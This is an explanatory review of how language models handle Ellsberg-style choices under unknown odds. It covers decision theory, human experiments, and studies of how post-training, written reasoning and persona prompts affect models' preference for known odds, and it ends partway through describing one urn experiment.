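# How post-training, step-by-step reasoning and persona prompts change language models' choices under ambiguity

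## Risk, ambiguity and the stages of training a language model

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds, when the chooser has no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. Economists and psychologists have studied it in people since 1961, when the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described two betting problems in which many careful people make choices that violate the standard theory of rational choice. Researchers have since given such problems to language models, the text-predicting systems behind chat assistants. These models are trained in several stages before release, and a model's answer to a betting question may depend on which stages it has gone through, whether it reasons in writing before it answers, and what character the prompt gives it.

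A choice involves risk when the chooser knows the probabilities, as with a fair coin, and ambiguity when the probabilities are unknown or only partly specified. Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity*. A person can dislike both, so the two are easy to confuse. Someone who takes a sure 40 dollars over an even chance of 100 shows an attitude to risk, because the odds are known. Someone who would happily bet on the coin, but not on an urn with unknown contents, shows an attitude to ambiguity.

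### Ellsberg's two problems

In the two-urn problem, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an undisclosed proportion. A bet pays 100 dollars if the ball drawn is the named colour. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the bet is on red or on black.

Each choice is reasonable on its own, but no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can justify both. Call that probability p. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies that p is below 0.5, and preferring it for a bet on black implies that 1 − p, the probability of black, is also below 0.5. The two probabilities would then add up to less than 1, although the ball is certain to be red or black. A chooser who thinks p is 0.4 should prefer the unknown urn when betting on black, because it offers a 0.6 chance of winning instead of 0.5. If p is 0.5, the urns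 are equally good and the chooser has no reason to strictly prefer either.

A chooser who thinks both urns offer a 0.5 chance of winning can pick the known urn every time without contradicting anything. With an even 50–50 urn, a high choose-known rate (the share of trials in which the chooser takes the known odds) could therefore come from mild ambiguity aversion or from a habit of breaking ties in one direction. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) removes the tie by changing the numbers slightly. Its known urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls, its unknown urn holds 100 balls that are green or yellow, and the subject may bet on white, green or yellow. Whatever the subject believes about the unknown urn, either green or yellow has a chance of at least 0.5, while white has 0.49, so no single prior (an initial assignment of probabilities) can support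 a bet on white.

Ellsberg's three-colour problem uses only one urn, which holds 90 balls. Of these, 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chooser first picks between bets I and II, then between III and IV. The table gives the payoffs in dollars.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 100 | 0 |
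| III | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People commonly prefer I to II and IV to III. Bet I wins with probability 1/3, so preferring it to II implies that the probability of black is below 1/3. Bet IV wins with probability 2/3, and III wins with 1/3 plus the probability of yellow, so preferring IV implies that the probability of yellow is also below 1/3. Both can't be true, because the probabilities of black and yellow must add up to 2/3. Pawitan and Lee (2021) explain in *On rereading Savage* that this pattern violates what the statistician Leonard Savage named the sure-thing principle, under which a feature that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Yellow pays nothing in both I and II, and 100 dollars in both III and IV. The only difference within either pair is whether red or black wins, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

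### One prior or many

The theory under attack is subjective expected utility, which Savage set out in 1954. He began with seven postulates about preferences between acts, an act being anything whose outcome depends on the state of the world. In Pawitan and Lee's statement of his theorem, a person's preferences satisfy the postulates if and only if there is one probability distribution P over states, and one bounded utility function u over outcomes, such that the person ranks acts by their expected utility. With finitely many states this is

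value of an act = sum over states of P(state) × u(outcome in that state).

The person need not be aware of having either P or u. Under risk, P is the stated odds, but under ambiguity the person has to supply it. Maximising expected value is the special case in which utility rises in proportion to money.

Risk aversion cannot reconcile the choices in Ellsberg's experiment with expected utility. Every bet pays 100 dollars or nothing, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The expected utility of a bet is then its probability of winning, whatever shape u takes in between. Two people with the same prior should therefore rank the two urns the same way, however much their attitudes to risk differ. It also follows that even a well-run experiment on gambles with stated odds does not show how the same chooser would treat unknown odds.

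Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave up the single prior in their maxmin expected utility theory of 1989. A maxmin chooser holds a whole set of priors, works out the expected utility of a bet under each, and values the bet at the lowest figure. Alpha-maxmin softens this by also giving weight to the best case:

value = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility).

With α = 1 this is plain maxmin, and a larger α means more aversion.

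Suppose a bet pays one unit of utility with a probability known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. A maxmin chooser values it at 0.3. A chooser with a single prior spread symmetrically over the range values it at 0.5, and an alpha-maxmin chooser with α = 0.75 values it at 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.40. If offered a known 0.45 chance of the same prize instead, the maxmin and alpha-maxmin choosers accept, while the chooser with the symmetric prior keeps the ambiguous bet. If the bet is on drawing red from a two-colour urn, the same range applies to black, so the maxmin chooser values a bet on either colour at 0.3 and prefers to bet on a 50–50 urn in both cases. These choices are consistent because the worst prior is different for each colour.

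A chooser with α = 1 who thinks the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6 would also say 0.40. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) note in *Ever since Ellsberg* that under alpha-maxmin in general, choices alone do not separate how pessimistic someone is from how wide a range of odds they consider. A language model that puts a low value on an ambiguous bet could likewise be showing pessimism or considering a wide range of odds.

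Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, did not think ambiguity aversion was an error. He described it as deliberate, orderly and possible to capture in a simple decision rule. Savage himself was among the people whose choices violated his postulates when Ellsberg tried the problems on them. Pawitan and Lee work through a betting argument against ambiguity aversion, using the three-colour urn. If utility is linear in money, a bet that pays 100 dollars on red is worth about 33 dollars, and one that pays 100 on black or yellow is worth about 67. An ambiguity-averse person might price a bet on black at 30 dollars and a bet on red or yellow at 65. A trader who buys both from this person pays 95 dollars and collects 100 whatever colour is drawn. This profit is guaranteed only if both bets depend on the same draw, and Pawitan and Lee concede that with separate draws it is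 not obvious that the aversion violates anything. A model that becomes more ambiguity-neutral has therefore moved towards Savage's theory, but it has not necessarily become more rational.

### Measuring an attitude to unknown odds

A choose-known rate shows which urn someone prefers but is a poor measure of how strongly they prefer it. A person who would switch to the unknown urn for the slightest improvement and one who would switch only if the prize were doubled can both pick the known urn in every trial.

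The matching probability measures the strength of a chooser's attitude to ambiguity. It is the known chance of winning a prize that the chooser finds exactly as good as a bet that pays the same prize if an ambiguous event occurs. An experimenter can find it by offering known chances of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and so on, and noting where the chooser switches from the ambiguous bet to the known chance. Because the prize is the same on both sides, the shape of the utility function does not affect the result, as Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016) stress in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*. This is an advantage over asking people what they would pay. In the urn experiments that Kratochvíl and colleagues collected, for instance, participants named the most they would stake to enter a lottery. A low stake could reflect dislike of the risk or of the ambiguity, and since the size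 of the stake also affected who got to play, the researchers treat it only as a proxy for willingness to pay.

One matching probability still mixes attitude with belief. If a chooser matches red at 0.40, perhaps they dislike the unknown urn, or perhaps they just think that it holds more black balls. Asking about both colours removes the doubt. Write m(red) and m(black) for the two matching probabilities. The index of ambiguity aversion is

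1 − m(red) − m(black).

A chooser with m(red) = 0.42 and m(black) = 0.44 has an index of 0.14 and is ambiguity averse. One with m(red) = 0.40 and m(black) = 0.60 has an index of 0 and is ambiguity neutral, but believes black is more likely. The maxmin chooser who matched both colours at 0.3 has an index of 0.4. A chooser with an index below zero is ambiguity seeking. Baillon and colleagues average the index over three events and their complements, which makes it more reliable. The method also works for events outside the laboratory. Their experiment used movements of the Amsterdam stock index, where nobody can assume the possible outcomes are equally likely.

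They also warn against relying on this index alone. In experiments, people are most averse to ambiguity when an event is nearly certain, are often neutral at moderate likelihoods, and tend to seek ambiguity when the event is unlikely. Their second index measures this weaker response to likelihood, which they call insensitivity. It uses three mutually exclusive events and compares the average matching probability for pairs of events with the average for single events. The index is 3 times the amount by which the difference falls short of 1/3, so 0 is neutral and 1 is complete insensitivity. If single events average 0.38 and pairs average 0.58, the aversion index is 1 − 0.38 − 0.58 = 0.04, which is close to neutral, but the insensitivity index is 3 × (1/3 − 0.20) = 0.4. If the three events are equally likely, this chooser overvalues bets with a one-in-three chance and undervalues bets with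 a two-in-three chance. A test on two evenly balanced colours would miss this pattern.

### How people choose

Kuzmics and colleagues cite a survey by Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets of 39 Ellsberg-type experiments, in which slightly more than half of subjects on average counted as ambiguity averse. Nearly half did not, so a language model without ambiguity aversion would still resemble many people.

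The measured rate of ambiguity aversion also depends on how the experiment is designed. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, let subjects choose which events to bet on, and found a large majority neutral, many incoherent, and few either averse or seeking. Part of the explanation may be that subjects who choose their own colour need not suspect that somebody has stacked the unknown urn against it. Many experiments also pay for one randomly selected decision. Dembo and colleagues cite work in which this practice roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion in an Ellsberg design, because subjects can use the random selection to hedge.

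The experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues raises doubt about what ambiguity aversion consists of. Its 27 subjects were to see two balls drawn, with replacement, from the green-and-yellow urn, and had to state in advance how they would bet after each possible result. Seventeen would bet on white, with its 0.49 chance, after either mixed result (green then yellow, or yellow then green). They would have had a better chance by betting on green after one order and on yellow after the other. The two orders are equally likely whatever the urn contains. If the share of green balls is g, this plan wins with probability g after one order and 1 − g after the other, which averages to 0.5. Because that average doesn't depend on g, even a maxmin chooser should prefer this plan to betting on white.

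Two thirds of the participants (18 of 27, 95 percent confidence interval 46 to 83 percent) chose plans that some other plan beats in this way. The sample is small, and confusion could explain the result. But of the 17 who bet on white after both mixed results, 15 said they would also have bet on white with no sample draws. Their behaviour looks more like a simple preference for known odds than careful pessimism over a set of priors.

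Dembo and colleagues have much more data on each person. They reanalysed a 2014 experiment in which 154 people each made 50 investment decisions. Each time, they divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities adding up to 2/3, as in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Subjects could avoid the ambiguity by holding equal amounts of the two securities that paid out in those states. For comparison, 168 other people did the same task knowing that each state had a probability of 1/3.

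The analysis scores each person on each theory by how far every budget would have to shrink before the choices fitted the theory. A score of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0.9 means that the person wasted up to a tenth of the budget through inconsistency. None of the 154 people fitted subjective expected utility perfectly. Their scores for expected utility were distributed much like those of the group with known odds, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). There was also no significant difference on a weaker standard, which requires only that the choices fit some sensible utility function (p = 0.43). Unknown odds did not make people noticeably less consistent, though a small difference could go undetected in groups of this size.

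Ambiguity still affected the subjects' choices. Only 28.6 percent of subjects scored above 0.9 under subjective expected utility, against 68.2 percent under the broad class of theories that allow many priors. A looser theory always fits better, so Dembo and colleagues ran the same comparison on simulated subjects who chose at random but were as consistent with a single prior as the real subjects. The fit improved more for the real subjects. Many of their departures from a single prior were of the kind that ambiguity attitudes produce.

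People also differed widely. The best-fitting α was just above 0.5, which indicates mild aversion. Alpha-maxmin fit 42.9 percent of subjects better, while a model with one prior but without the expected-utility formula fit 44.8 percent better. One subject put nearly everything into the cheapest security round after round, as a risk-neutral investor would, and scored 0.994 under expected utility. Another held nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain securities throughout, and scored 0.660 under expected utility but 0.852 under alpha-maxmin. Because human attitudes vary this much, a language model that gives the same averse answer a hundred times reproduces only one kind of person.

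### What each stage of training changes

Developers build a language model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In the first stage, they train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting base model does not consistently answer questions. Given the two-urn problem, it might continue with an answer or with another exercise, as if the text came from a textbook. A researcher can still infer a choice by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the names of the two options.

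Instruction tuning continues training on a smaller set of requests paired with good responses, which teaches the model to respond to requests. Preference training then uses judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those judgments and train the language model to score well on it, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its starting version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Models labelled "Instruct" have often had both kinds of training, in which case a difference between a base model and its Instruct version reflects their combined effect. Isolating the effect of preference training requires a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from between the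 two stages.

A reasoning model has been trained further, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics and programming, to write out a chain of thought before it answers. A conversational model answers without one. Some models let the user turn the thinking mode on and off. Comparing answers in the two modes isolates the effect of the written reasoning, because the weights stay the same. The comparison does not show how the reasoning training changed the weights, because the model has had that training in both modes.

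A persona prompt changes the model's input but not its weights. For example, a user might tell the model to answer as a cautious pensioner or a professional gambler. If the answers change, that shows the model can play the role. Measuring the attitude it has without a persona requires a separate test.

### Where aversion might come from, and what might remove it

Language models may pick up ambiguity aversion from human text, because people write advice, stories and arguments in which known odds look safer than unknown ones. If so, the aversion should already be present in the base model. But the training text very likely also includes decades of writing about Ellsberg, so a model could give the textbook answer about urns without having a general tendency to avoid unknown odds. Putting the same bet in unfamiliar terms, with no balls or colours, would help show whether the tendency is general.

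Preference training could also be the source of ambiguity aversion. Human raters may favour answers that sound careful, such as advice to take the bet with known odds. If so, the base model should be close to ambiguity-neutral, and the aversion should appear between the instruction-tuned checkpoint and the preference-trained one. Raters' preference for caution might also lead a model to choose safe amounts over gambles with stated odds, but that would be a change in risk attitude, so ambiguity aversion would still need a separate test.

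Explicit calculation should work in the opposite direction. A model that reasons in writing can note that nothing favours either colour, assign 0.5 to each, and see that the two urns have the same expected value. But equal values give it no reason to choose the unknown urn, and a model that breaks ties in favour of the known one would still have a choose-known rate of 100 percent. Making the unknown bet pay more would test the effect of calculation. If the unknown bet pays 110 dollars and the known bet pays 100, a symmetric prior gives expected values of 55 and 50 dollars, and a model that acts on its arithmetic should switch to the unknown urn. It may not, since reasoning models can maximise expected value when the odds are stated and still prefer the known urn.

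All three influences could affect the same model. Human text might give the base model a mild aversion to ambiguity, preference training might strengthen it, and written reasoning might then remove most of it, so that the released model looks neutral. A single test of the released model would not reveal these changes. To trace them, researchers would need to offer the same ambiguous bet, with a premium on the unknown side, to successive checkpoints of one model and then to the finished model with its reasoning switched on and off.

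## Ellsberg's question put to chat models

The most direct way to test whether a language model dislikes unknown odds is to ask it the question Ellsberg asked people. Two groups of researchers did this with chat models released between 2022 and 2024, all of which now have successors. In both studies the models chose the known odds, as an ambiguity-averse person would. But neither study rules out the possibility that the models were indifferent between the options and broke the tie in favour of the known odds.

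### GPT-4 on two paradoxes

Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 one paradox about risk and one about ambiguity. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0, but the answers still varied somewhat between runs. They report that each choice was more frequent than chance would predict (p < 0.01), but not how many runs they did. Reaching that p-value would take at least seven runs, even if every answer agreed.

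The paradox about risk comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953, and it has two variants. In the first, gambles A and B both pay some amount z with probability 0.66. Otherwise A pays 2,500 dollars with probability 0.33 and nothing with probability 0.01, while B pays 2,400 dollars with probability 0.34. The difference in expected utility is

0.33 × u(2,500) − 0.34 × u(2,400),

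which does not depend on z. Anyone who maximises expected utility should therefore make the same choice whatever z is. In a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 83 percent of people chose A when z was zero, but only 18 percent did when z was 2,400 dollars, which makes B a sure thing.

In the second variant, A pays 4,000 dollars with probability 0.8r and B pays 3,000 dollars with probability r. Changing r scales both expected utilities equally, so again it should not affect the choice. Yet 65 percent of people chose A when r was 0.25, and 20 percent when r was 1.

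GPT-4 chose A every time. It calculated the two expected values and took the higher one, even when that meant choosing an expected 2,409 dollars over a certain 2,400, though it noted that a very risk-averse person might prefer the certain amount. By maximising expected value, GPT-4 followed a narrower rule than expected utility theory, which would also have allowed it to choose B every time.

To test choice under ambiguity, Nobandegani and colleagues used the three-colour urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. GPT-4 chose first between a bet on red and a bet on yellow, then between "red or black" and "yellow or black", with a separate draw for each pair. In the human data they cite, about 60 percent of people chose red in the first pair and about 72 percent chose yellow or black in the second. GPT-4 made the same two choices, which violate subjective expected utility if both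 preferences are strict.

GPT-4's explanation for its first choice was that there might be no yellow balls, whereas red guaranteed a one-in-three chance. This is close to maxmin reasoning. Its explanation for the second choice was that 60 certain winning balls gave the better chance because the other option would have fewer than 90 if any ball were yellow. This is wrong because the relevant comparison is with 60, and "red or black" has more than 60 winning balls whenever fewer than 30 are yellow. Because of this mistake, Nobandegani and colleagues advise caution about calling the pattern ambiguity aversion.

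The two paradoxes are also not equally hard for a model that calculates expected values. In every Allais problem one gamble has the higher expected value, so the calculation settles the choice. In the Ellsberg problem, a model that has no reason to expect more black balls than yellow should value the two bets in each pair equally. A perfect expected-value maximiser could make GPT-4's choices by breaking both ties in favour of the known odds. We therefore can't conclude from this contrast that GPT-4 was rational about risk and irrational about ambiguity.

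The researchers then added an "invariance principle" to the prompt, which told the model to remove any event common to both options before choosing between them. This is Savage's sure-thing principle written as a procedure. GPT-4 removed the black balls from the second pair, which left red against yellow, and chose red. It now favoured red in both pairs, as subjective expected utility allows.

The prompt did not make GPT-4 neutral about unknown odds, though. It still justified choosing red by saying that 30 red balls were guaranteed and there might be fewer yellow ones. After removing the black balls, it applied the same caution to the second pair of bets as to the first, and so took a bet whose odds were unknown in the original problem. Some explanations were also faulty with the principle in place. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could follow a consistency rule when given one, but it is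 weaker evidence about GPT-4's attitude to ambiguity.

### Four hundred identical answers

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran a much larger study. They tested a large model, a smaller version of it and a predecessor from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, twelve models in all. The models answered sixteen questions from the psychology literature, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. Each model got each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5, which allows its answers to vary.

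The question about ambiguity was Ellsberg's two-urn problem. The model chose an urn for a bet paying 20 dollars on red, then an urn for the same bet on black. Bini and colleagues classed each response as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are) or other. The human-like response in this problem is to choose the urn with the known mix of colours for both bets.

The table shows the four large models' results on all six preference questions. Each cell lists the percentage of human-like responses, then the percentage of rational ones. Any remainder is "other".

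| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion (the two urns) | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Diminishing sensitivity (avoiding a gamble over gains but taking an equivalent one over losses) | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Loss aversion (refusing an even bet to win 110 dollars or lose 100) | 0 / 100 | 66 / 34 | 88 / 12 | 0 / 100 |
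| Probability weighting (overvaluing a 1-in-1,000 chance) | 0 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 28 |
| Narrow framing (making a trip to save 5 dollars only if the item is cheap) | 81 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Hyperbolic discounting (being impatient only when one reward is immediate) | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 7 |

The urn question is the only one of the sixteen on which all four models gave the human-like response every time. Bini and colleagues plot the results for the other eight models but don't tabulate them.

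"Human-like" here means matching the most common human answer. A group of 400 people would not agree so completely, because human attitudes to ambiguity vary widely. The researchers treat each call to a model as a separate participant, but 100 calls with the same prompt mostly show how consistently the model gives the same answer.

The prompt also listed the known urn first in both scenarios, so a model that always took the first option would have scored 100 percent. The order probably doesn't explain GPT-4's answers, because Nobandegani and colleagues listed the known odds first in one pair and second in the other, and a version of GPT-4 chose them both times. There is no such check for the other three models. Both colours appeared in the same prompt, so a model could also have repeated its first answer.

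More seriously, the prizes were equal and the model had no way to report indifference, so these answers too could come from breaking ties. To be classed as rational, a model would presumably have had to choose a different urn for each colour, and a model that was indifferent between the urns would have no particular reason to do that.

The response format required the model to choose first and then explain its choice in fewer than 50 words, so it could not work through the odds in writing before choosing. The results describe quick answers from chat models, and a model that can reason first might answer differently.

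### Newer models looked more human, but why?

On the six preference questions, the newer and larger models tended to be more human-like. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten belief questions, the newer and larger models tended to be less human-like and gave more correct answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten.

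Bini and colleagues estimated these differences while controlling for the company. On preference questions, the large newer models were 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give a human-like answer and 23 points less likely to give a rational one. On belief questions, they were 41 points more likely to give a rational answer. Large models were also 33 points less likely than small ones of the same generation to answer preference questions rationally, and 24 points more likely to answer belief questions rationally. They gave more human-like answers than small models on preference questions, but that difference was not statistically significant.

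These estimates pool all six preference questions, and only one involves ambiguity, so they can't show whether ambiguity aversion grew with model size or between generations. Six questions is also a small sample for generalising about preferences. The ordering by size is somewhat uncertain too, because GPT-4o counts as the small version of GPT-4 even though it came out a year later and scored slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

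The researchers suggest that RLHF may partly explain why the models' preferences became more human-like, because advanced models rely on it more and it trains models to fit human preferences as expressed in feedback. They do not test this conjecture.

The data could not test whether RLHF explains the differences between generations, because the paper says all twelve models had it, including the oldest, which leaves no model without RLHF for comparison. The generations also differ in many other ways. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. The other three companies moved to mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each token. Anthropic also used Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. RLHF is an even less obvious explanation for the differences between large and small models of the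 same generation, unless the larger ones had more of it or responded to it more strongly.

Other kinds of post-training may have the opposite effect. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) examines choices between gambles and identifies training for mathematical reasoning as a key difference between models that behave more rationally and those that do not. That finding concerns risk rather than ambiguity, but it makes it harder to attribute a change between model generations to RLHF alone. Comparing training stages directly would provide better evidence.

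### Telling the model to be rational

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by telling the model, in one sentence at the start of the prompt, to think of itself as a rational investor who uses the expected utility framework. Averaged over the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by 3.3 points on belief questions, though the increase on belief questions was only marginally significant. Telling the model to act as a real-world retail investor lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points.

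It is unclear whether the rational-investor sentence affected answers to the urn question. The 4.3-point rise is an average over six preference questions, so it could reflect a rise of about 26 points on the urn question and no change on the other five, or it could equally have come entirely from the other five. There is some reason to expect little change on the urn question, because a model that follows expected utility theory and assigns both colours equal probability would still get the same expected utility from either urn.

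The sentence also made models 11 points more likely to label their own reasoning as analytical, and answers with that label were 40 points more likely to be rational. But models gave the label after the choice, in the same reply, so it describes the answer and does not show that the model calculated anything beforehand. The correlation therefore does not establish that deliberation reduces bias.

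More detailed instructions did not work better. On three questions about risk, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no statistically significant effect beyond that of the rational-investor sentence. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and telling the models to avoid the mistakes it described lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points and raised the share of human-like answers by 20. Bini and colleagues suspect information overload. The summary may instead have led the models to reproduce the biases it described.

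Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this second possibility on GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The models accepted or rejected coin-toss bets with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss that varied. They first received the abstract of one of three meta-analyses of loss aversion, which estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as equal gains. The models showed more loss aversion when the abstract reported a higher estimate, even when the text described loss aversion as a bias.

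The models were told to use only the information provided, which probably encouraged them to imitate the behavior described in the abstracts, and the odds were known rather than ambiguous. Because the abstracts were in the prompt, the experiment does not establish that papers in a model's training data have the same effect. It does make it more plausible that a model could learn a bias from the research that documents it.

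### When the question is famous

Training data is a particular worry with Ellsberg's urns, because a model may have read the problem and its usual answer many times. Nobandegani and colleagues point out that OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, which may include their examples. They recommend inventing new versions of the paradoxes, confirming that people respond to them in the usual way, and only then giving them to a model. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, raise the same concern about a well-known framing problem.

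Recall could also explain the split that Bini and colleagues found between preferences and beliefs. One of their belief questions describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which can't be more probable than the first. Textbooks present this as a mistake and give the right answer. They usually present the Ellsberg problem as a fact about what people choose, and there is much less agreement that those choices are wrong. A model that recalled both discussions would look rational about Linda and human-like about the urns. Larger models and models trained on more text should recall more, so recall could produce both trends without RLHF.

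Like the conjecture about RLHF, this explanation is untested, and GPT-4's answers to the Allais problems count against a simple version of it. The human pattern in those problems is just as famous, but GPT-4 calculated the expected values and did not follow it. Perhaps recall has more influence when calculation produces a tie. Results on the diminishing-sensitivity question partly fit this idea. The sure amount there equals the gamble's expected value, and three of the four large models gave the human-like answer every time, though Llama 3 70B never did.

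*Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to look for recall. It uses ten scenarios for each of eight biases, designed to distinguish reasoning about the particular case from a stock response. Four models passed 79 to 88 percent of the scenarios on loss aversion, but only 5 to 15 percent of those on representativeness, the tendency to judge probability by resemblance that people show in the Linda problem. Yet all four large models in the study by Bini and colleagues answered the original Linda question correctly every time. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the comparison is loose, but familiarity with the original question would produce this kind of gap. Ambiguity aversion was not among the eight biases, and the results vary too much between biases to predict how models would have done on it.

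A better test would change both the story and the numbers. For example, a model could choose between two batches of 100 seeds. In the first, exactly 49 seeds will flower. In the second, every seed will produce either a blue or a white flower, in unknown proportions. The model would win by drawing a flowering seed from the first batch or by correctly guessing the flower colour of a seed drawn from the second. These are the odds in the urn experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, so a tie could no longer explain a preference for the first batch. A model that had only memorised the answer about red and black balls would also be less likely to recognise the problem.

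### The question put to newer models

There is less evidence about models from 2025 and 2026. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested open models, including Qwen3 and Olmo3, on a close variant of the two-urn choice with varied stakes. Most of them chose the urn with known odds nearly every time. The preference for known odds therefore persists in models newer than those Bini and colleagues tested, at least on a problem that closely resembles the original.

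Other studies present gambles with unknown odds but don't measure the models' attitude to those odds. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* covers 1,500 responses by GPT-4o to Ellsberg-style gambles at five temperatures. It uses the gambles to study sensitivity to expected utility, which *From Insurance to Urns*, on the same website, distinguishes from testing for ambiguity aversion.

Chandramouli and Gernand tested several newer models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Two of their four scenarios gave the chance of success as a range of 10 to 50 percent. But the alternative was a certain outcome, so a model's choice to avoid the gamble could reflect aversion to either risk or ambiguity. The model might also have used the range's midpoint, 30 percent, to calculate that the gamble would save 180 units on average, fewer than the certain 200.

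Their main result concerns framing. When they described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, the share of safe choices fell by 27 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. This is relevant to the urn studies because Bini and colleagues put the urn question to their models in a single wording.

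## The same urn choice with reasoning switched on and off

If written reasoning removes the preference for known odds, a model should choose differently when its thinking mode is on. *Sparks of Rationality* comes closest to testing this. It gave several open models, some with thinking both on and off, the two-urn choice and gambles with stated odds. Thinking brought the models' choices on the gambles close to expected-value maximisation. On the urns, most models took the known odds nearly every time, and thinking did not remove the preference. But as in the earlier urn studies, the models could have been indifferent between the urns and taken the known odds only to break the tie.

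The study tested Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo3 with 7 billion, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. Most of these are small by current standards. Qwen3 lets the user turn thinking on and off, so comparing the two modes holds the weights fixed. Olmo3 comes as separate Think and Instruct models, which differ in training as well as in whether they reason in writing. Llama 3.1 has no thinking mode. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether a preference existed before post-training.

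The researchers had each model always produce its most probable next token, so an identical prompt should get an identical answer. Variation between trials came from changes in the prize size, the wording and the order of the options.

### Thinking and stated odds

The researchers first tested whether the model satisfied four axioms that together imply expected utility maximisation for lotteries with given probabilities. To test completeness, they swapped the order of two options and checked whether the model chose the same one. To test transitivity, they looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. To test continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, and raised p from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5. A consistent model should switch from the sure amount to the gamble only once. Independence requires that mixing the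 same outcome into both options leaves the preference unchanged. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should therefore prefer a 67 percent chance of $30 to a 67 percent chance of $20, if both options pay $10 otherwise.

Thinking models satisfied the axioms more often than the other models did. But the prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so high scores on those two axioms partly reflect following that instruction. A model could also score high on all four axioms and still be strongly ambiguity averse, because a maxmin chooser, who values a bet by the worst odds it might have, behaves exactly like an expected utility maximiser when the odds are stated.

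The experiments on risky choice included no such instruction. A model chose between a sure amount and a gamble with a stated chance of winning, which ranged from 30 to 70 percent across gambles. The researchers set the prize so that the gamble's expected value was 5 to 15 percent above or below the sure amount. For example, a 40 percent chance of $55 has an expected value of $22, so an expected-value maximiser should take it over a sure $20. It should refuse the same chance of $45, which has an expected value of $18.

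Without thinking, the models' willingness to gamble often hardly changed as the gamble became better or worse. With thinking, it rose steeply around the point where the two options had equal expected value. When the researchers fitted a utility curve with exponent ρ, thinking models typically had a ρ close to 1, which means that their utility rose nearly in proportion to money. Their steep switch at equal expected value, across a wide range of winning chances, also implies that they distorted probabilities little, if at all.

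Another experiment offered coin-flip bets with possible gains and losses between $5 and $14. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models showed almost no loss aversion, weighting losses and gains about equally. Without thinking, several models became more willing to accept a bet as the possible loss grew, which suggests that they had not understood the task. Thinking therefore made these models respond sensibly to the amounts, rather than removing a human-like bias.

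### Thinking and unknown odds

The prompt described one urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and another with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball from either urn paid the same prize, such as $30, and drawing a black ball paid nothing. The researchers varied the prize and the wording, randomized the order of the two options, and recorded how often the model chose the urn with the known ratio at each prize.

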